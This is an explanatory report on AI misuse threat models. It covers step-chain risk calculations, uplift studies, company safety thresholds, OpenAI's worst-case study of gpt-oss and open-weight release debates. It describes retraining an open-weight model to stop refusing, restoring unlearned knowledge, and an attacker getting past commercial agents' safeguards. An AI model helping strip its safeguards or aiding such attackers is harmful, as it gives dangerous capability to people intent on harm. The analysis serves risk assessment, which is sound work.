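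### Barriers outside the model

Some protection doesn't depend on the AI company. Suppliers that make DNA to order can screen orders, so that even someone who knows what to ask for can't easily buy dangerous genetic material. Software companies and their customers can patch known flaws so that attacks on them fail. These barriers apply whichever model an attacker uses, including an open-weight one, and even if the attacker uses no AI.

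Better models can weaken DNA screening. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, neither the group with AI from 2025 nor the group without it scored any points on a task about DNA screening. The research version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8% on SecureBio's benchmark of the same kind of ability. These figures don't give a rate of progress, because the tests differ and the second measures an AI agent working alone. The 69.8% also isn't the chance of obtaining dangerous material, because the benchmark covers screening software but not a supplier's other checks, such as asking who the customer is. But the result means that a model's safeguards now help protect DNA screening, so if they fail, the screening could be weakened too.

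Patching has also become more urgent. Sperisen and colleagues point out that unskilled attackers used to need code from a better programmer to exploit even a known flaw, but a coding agent can now write it on demand. More people can therefore exploit any flaw left open, so each patch stops more potential attackers than it used to. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that companies keep patching known flaws and prepare for more persistent attackers. A patch can't protect against a flaw that nobody has reported, and some of the newest models can find those too.

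## How do these findings combine into threat models?

Risk assessors combine these findings by treating harm as a series of steps that must all succeed. Someone must intend harm, get access to a capable model, obtain the knowledge they lack and carry out the work. In biology, laboratory work still seems to stop most people. In cyberattacks, AI agents can carry out most of the work, so safety depends more on who can use the best models and how well networks are defended.

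### Multiplying the steps

The method comes from Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), which asks whether a biological attack is more likely to come from the many people with few resources or the few with many. Their model gives each actor a level of power, roughly their skill and resources, and a chance of passing each step. The chance of completing the chain is the product of those chances. For the steps that matter with AI, the calculation is

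expected successes = people who intend harm × P(access) × P(knowledge) × P(execution)

where P is the probability of passing a step. The table uses invented numbers for 200 people who all have access.

| | Obtains the knowledge | Executes | Succeeds | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 1 |
| With a helpful model | 40% | 5% | 2% | 4 |
| With perfect knowledge | 100% | 5% | 5% | 10 |

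Even perfect knowledge from the model can't raise the success rate above 5%, because 95% of people would still fail at execution. Perfect execution without better knowledge would raise it to 10%. Doubling the chance of passing any one step doubles the success rate, but that chance can't double for a step most people already pass. The hardest step therefore has the most room for improvement, and *Who Should We Fear More* likewise finds that the hardest step is the main limit on what actors can do.

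The number of steps also affects whether strong or weak actors pose the greater threat. Suppose a strong actor passes each step 90% of the time and a weak one 30%, and there are 1,000 weak actors for every strong one. With seven steps, strong actors account for about twice as many expected successes as weak ones. With six steps, weak actors account for slightly more than strong ones, and with four steps, they account for about twelve times as many. An AI agent that takes over several steps could therefore shift the danger towards less skilled people, even if the remaining steps became no easier.

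Sandberg and Nelson's results depend on assumptions about how power is distributed and how it affects success. The results can guide reasoning about the problem, but they don't measure real attackers.

### When one step affects another

Multiplying 10% by 5% assumes that people who obtain the knowledge are no better at execution than anyone else. That is unlikely, since training in a subject usually helps with both. Public-health assessors deal with this by estimating each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, as the Canadian guide *Estimating public health risks of infectious disease events* recommends. *A Risk Assessment of Antibiotic Pan-Drug-Resistance in the UK*, for example, multiplies the chance that a resistant bacterium emerges, the chance that it persists if it emerges, and the chance that it spreads if it persists.

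The number of people who can both obtain dangerous knowledge and use it can depend heavily on whether the two abilities go together. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 100 can obtain the knowledge and 50 could put it into practice. If the abilities are unrelated, about 5 people have both. If they tend to go together, 40 might. In this example, an AI model then raises the number who can obtain the knowledge from 100 to 400.

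| | Abilities unrelated | Abilities go together |
|---|---|---|
| Can succeed without AI | 5 | 40 |
| Can succeed with AI | 20 | At most 50 |
| Added by AI | 15 | At most 10 |
| Ratio | 4 | At most 1.25 |

When people who can use dangerous knowledge are also more likely to have it, a simple calculation that treats the two abilities as independent greatly underestimates the danger that existed before AI and overestimates how much AI adds. Most people who could use the knowledge already had it, so most of those who gain it from AI can't use it.

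The simple calculation can also underestimate what AI adds. A model that explains a subject may also help people correct their mistakes. If it raised the chance of obtaining the knowledge from 10% to 40% and the chance of execution from 5% to 10%, the overall chance of success would rise from 0.5% to 4%, an eightfold increase. An assessor relying on a study that measured only knowledge would expect a fourfold increase.

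AI may even change how many people try. In RAND's cyberattack trial, it seemed to help novices mainly to get started, so some people who would once have given up early may now continue. The chain also covers only one attempt, but people can learn from a failure and try again.

Chan and colleagues recommend modelling different kinds of actor separately. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but they still have to do the practical work. Insiders can bypass verification and monitoring, so safeguards on a model do less to stop them. Organised groups can pool their skills, which raises their chance of success. If five people work separately, each with the original 10% and 5% chances, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2.5%. It rises to about 9% if they work together and need only one person who can obtain the knowledge and one who can execute.

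### Why recovery and uplift figures don't fit the formula

The chain requires the share of people who could restore the knowledge, ask for what they need and recognise a correct answer, so published accuracy results can't go straight into it. For example, after unlearning with Li and colleagues' method, further training restored 90% of a model's lost accuracy on computer-security questions. That 90% is a share of test points, so it doesn't mean an attacker has a 90% chance of obtaining the knowledge.

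An uplift ratio already includes both the knowledge the model gave people and their ability to use it, so it isn't the probability of a single step. Multiplying it by a recovery rate can give absurd results. Suppose a model makes people 1.2 times as likely to succeed, and a suppressed version recovers 76% of its lost test score. The product is 0.91, which would mean the recovered model makes people less likely to succeed than having no model.

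Ratios can also mislead an assessor who applies them to a different starting point. Zhang and colleagues found that beginners with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering computer-based biology questions correctly. If 40% of people already pass a step, multiplying that percentage by 4.16 gives an impossible success rate of 166%. Multiplying the odds instead gives about 74%, although nobody knows whether the effect would be the same on a different task. Even specialists can confuse odds with probabilities. Chan and colleagues described the beginners with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, when they were actually about three and a half times as accurate.

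Chan and colleagues warn against comparing uplift figures from different kinds of study, which range from written tests to laboratory work. They want future trials to measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately, which would make the results much easier to fit into a chain. But researchers would have to give people a recovered model to learn how much it helps them. The main recovery experiments had no human participants, and the main trials with people used models that hadn't been through unlearning.

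### Which step limits each threat

The chain can still show where the main obstacle probably lies, even without reliable numbers for every step.

| | Main obstacle | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, hosted model | Laboratory work, after safeguards have restricted the model's help | Moderate for beginners, weak for trained people and for the effect of safeguards |
| Biology, open-weight model | Laboratory work | Moderate for beginners, but from trials of closed models; weak for trained people |
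| Cyberattack, hosted model | Getting the model's help despite its safeguards | Weak |
| Cyberattack, open-weight model | The model's ability, and defenders | Good for networks that nobody is watching, weak for defended ones |

In biology, the main evidence is the Active Site trial, in which few beginners completed the core tasks, with or without AI. Some failed because they chose the wrong materials, a mistake that better advice could prevent. As advice improves, practical work should therefore make up more of the remaining difficulty, at least for people without laboratory training.

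Publishing a model's weights mainly affects the earlier steps, access and knowledge, and doesn't teach anyone laboratory skills. Specialised biological tools are also widely available. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading tools, in which 61.5% of those classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

The same model can therefore pose different risks depending on how its developer releases it. In its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta could not rule out high chemical and biological risk when it tested the model without safeguards. It rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower with safeguards in place and access limited to Meta's chat service. That rating would not apply if Meta published the weights.

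In cyberattacks, an agent can supply both the knowledge and most of the execution, so a person has to complete fewer steps. If the model is hosted, the developer's safeguards are then one of the main barriers. These safeguards are far from complete, since the low-skilled attacker who broke into 14 companies used commercial agents. Nobody has measured how many other attackers the safeguards stop.

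An open-weight model has no such barrier, so the outcome depends largely on the model's ability, whether organisations have fixed known flaws, and whether anyone notices the intrusion. RAND's follow-up and AISI's tests provide little evidence on whether anyone would notice, because nobody was defending the networks.

### The attackers that companies assume

Companies also write their safety policies with a particular attacker in mind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model as "High" risk in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The text quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. This excludes many people most readers would call novices, such as those who have never studied science.

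In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic used a similar standard based on whether a model could significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. The policy has changed several times since, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. The company's recent assessments still refer to people with basic technical backgrounds.

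Google DeepMind emphasizes resources more than education. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, one of twelve company policies covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a model reaches the first threshold for these weapons if it helps actors with low to medium resources. Such an actor could be a biology graduate working alone or a small group with some money but no scientific training. The two would struggle with different steps.

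The policies also differ in how many steps they cover. OpenAI's threshold concerns creating a threat, while Anthropic's earlier wording also included deploying it. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Anthropic's earlier one, even if both companies had the same person in mind.

It is also unclear how many people a model would have to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's biology threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them, which would be 10 people or 100,000 in a group of 100,000. A threshold that specified a success rate as well as a type of person would be easier to test, though it would require much larger trials than any so far.

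OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks doesn't specify the attacker's background. A model reaches it by removing obstacles to larger-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target. Leaving the background out makes sense if an AI agent carries out most of the attack. In biology, where the attacker's background still matters, the companies mostly assume a partially informed attacker, but laboratory evidence is missing for this group.

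### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues studied how dangerous someone else could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

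This attacker is far more capable than the novice in OpenAI's biology threshold. The two assumptions are compatible because a skilled group could alter an open-weight model and share it with people who could not have altered it themselves. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their training material probably took more expertise than a novice has, so they use the results to help estimate the upper limit of what novices could gain.

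The researchers trained one version to stop refusing and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cyberattacks. Refusals of unsafe requests fell almost to zero, and the model could keep its general abilities. On one set of open-ended biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored higher than the experts. Testing only the released version would have revealed almost nothing about the model's knowledge.

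| Compared with | Biology | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed model o3 | One point better on one internal test and worse on the others; similar on average in SecureBio's tests | Worse on every test |
| Other open-weight models | Generally the most capable, but often by a small or uncertain margin | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | Not measured |

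In SecureBio's tests, the altered version of gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model at the time, when both could search the web. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was already possible. OpenAI took this conclusion into account when it decided to release the model.

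Specialised training barely improved the model's performance in cyberattacks. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Agents have since improved so much that these results are mainly of historical interest.

The study also tested a mild form of data filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. This doesn't conflict with the results from O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered much more heavily and tried to remove nearly all hazardous text.

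The researchers compared the most dangerous version of gpt-oss, which they had given additional training, with ordinary versions of other open-weight models. The comparison was cautious in this respect because it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to existing risk.

However, the estimate of the model's absolute danger may be too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were fairly simple, and they did not try restoring the text removed from the original training data. The closed model they used as a reference, o3, was also no longer OpenAI's most dangerous. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" in biology but was already treating the newer ChatGPT Agent as "High".

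### Beam's high score and its novice users

The company Reflection released its open-weight model Beam in November 2026. Beam answered 61% of questions correctly on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens. The expert reference was 31%, above the median score of biologists who answered questions in their own specialities.

The result shows that Beam knows a great deal, but it doesn't show that Beam's release added much. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, all 13 open-weight models in the comparison beat the expert reference, with scores from 48.3% to 61%. Only one percentage point separated the top five.

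Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education and had not studied beyond undergraduate level. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model, without knowing which one they had. They had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous biological task but did no laboratory work. A specialist graded the plans.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
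| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |

The large gap between the models' averages comes mostly from one person using Kimi K3, who scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without this person, the group's average falls to about 1.1. The trial is best understood as one person making some progress with Beam and two with Kimi K3, a difference that could easily be chance.

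Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help in biology. The trial can't establish that, because it had no group without AI and was too small to detect help that benefits only a few people. If a model enabled one novice in 20 to write a good plan, a group of ten would include no such person about 60% of the time. The person who scored 56 may have been unusually able or lucky, but an assessor can't ignore the highest score when a single success could cause great harm.

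The participants also had no scientific education, which is less training than the "novices" in OpenAI's policy or the people with basic technical backgrounds in Anthropic's have. Their low scores don't show what a biology graduate could do with a model that beats the expert reference by 30 points. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

Refusals could also explain some of the difference between the groups. Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous requests in BioTIER, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. If Beam's users scored lower partly because the model refused to help, that part of the difference would disappear once someone removed its refusals.

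The safety chapter of the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes extensive attempts to make Beam misbehave through its prompts and tools, but no test of a version retrained to stop refusing, so Reflection does not appear to have run one. The chapter therefore provides evidence about the model as released, but much less about how it would behave if people modified it.

Thinking Machines, another AI company, did test versions of its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small that were trained to comply with harmful requests. Its post *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these versions gave no new uplift in weapons-related or cyberattack tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company tested the right versions, but the post gives no scores, so readers can't judge how close the comparison was.

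### Is it enough that a model adds little?

OpenAI, Reflection and Thinking Machines all justified their releases partly by appealing to marginal risk. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one does little to stop an attacker but deprives researchers, small companies and defenders of a model they could study and adapt. Thinking Machines also argues that open models keep expertise from concentrating in a few laboratories.

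A fair comparison has to cover how easy the models are to use as well as their test scores. Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling might make existing dangerous abilities easier to use, for instance because it can work with images and sound. Reflection reports that Beam runs on a quarter to a third of the computing power that many similar models need. This helps honest users, but it could also make access easier for malicious ones, even if Beam contains no new dangerous knowledge.

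The main objection is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the best available model scores 30% on a dangerous task, and each new model scores 3 points higher than the last. No single release looks important, but after ten of them the best model scores 60%. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could reach high or critical risk without any obvious jump.

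The baseline is already moving in this way. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with earlier models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen). A year later, Reflection compared Beam with models including gpt-oss and Inkling, whose developers had released them after finding that they added little to existing risk. Beam can now serve as a comparison for the next model.

Reflection's rating system makes this hard to notice. Reflection rated Beam "Limited", meaning it causes no material shift in the balance between attackers and defenders and no material expansion of the threat compared with similar open-weight models. A model can meet the second condition even as the whole group of similar models becomes more dangerous. Readers may think "Limited" describes how much harm a model could do, when the rating depends largely on how dangerous similar models already are.

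Competition can weaken safeguards on closed models too. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI reserved the right to change its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. This could be reasonable if a safeguard no longer prevented anything. But if several companies follow the same rule, one careless release could lead all of them to lower their standards.

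A fixed baseline would prevent this drift. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so later releases don't change what counts as uplift. On its own, that test could block a model that adds nothing to what people can already download. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore needs to compare the model both with current models, to estimate what this release would change, and with the 2021 tools, to see how much uplift all the releases have added together.

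Developers also have options between keeping a model closed and publishing it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety instead of precedent. Thinking Machines describes stages that could include early access for defenders, monitored public access and further training on the company's own machines before any release of the weights. Since nobody can recall published weights, a mistaken assessment does much more harm at the last stage than at any earlier one.
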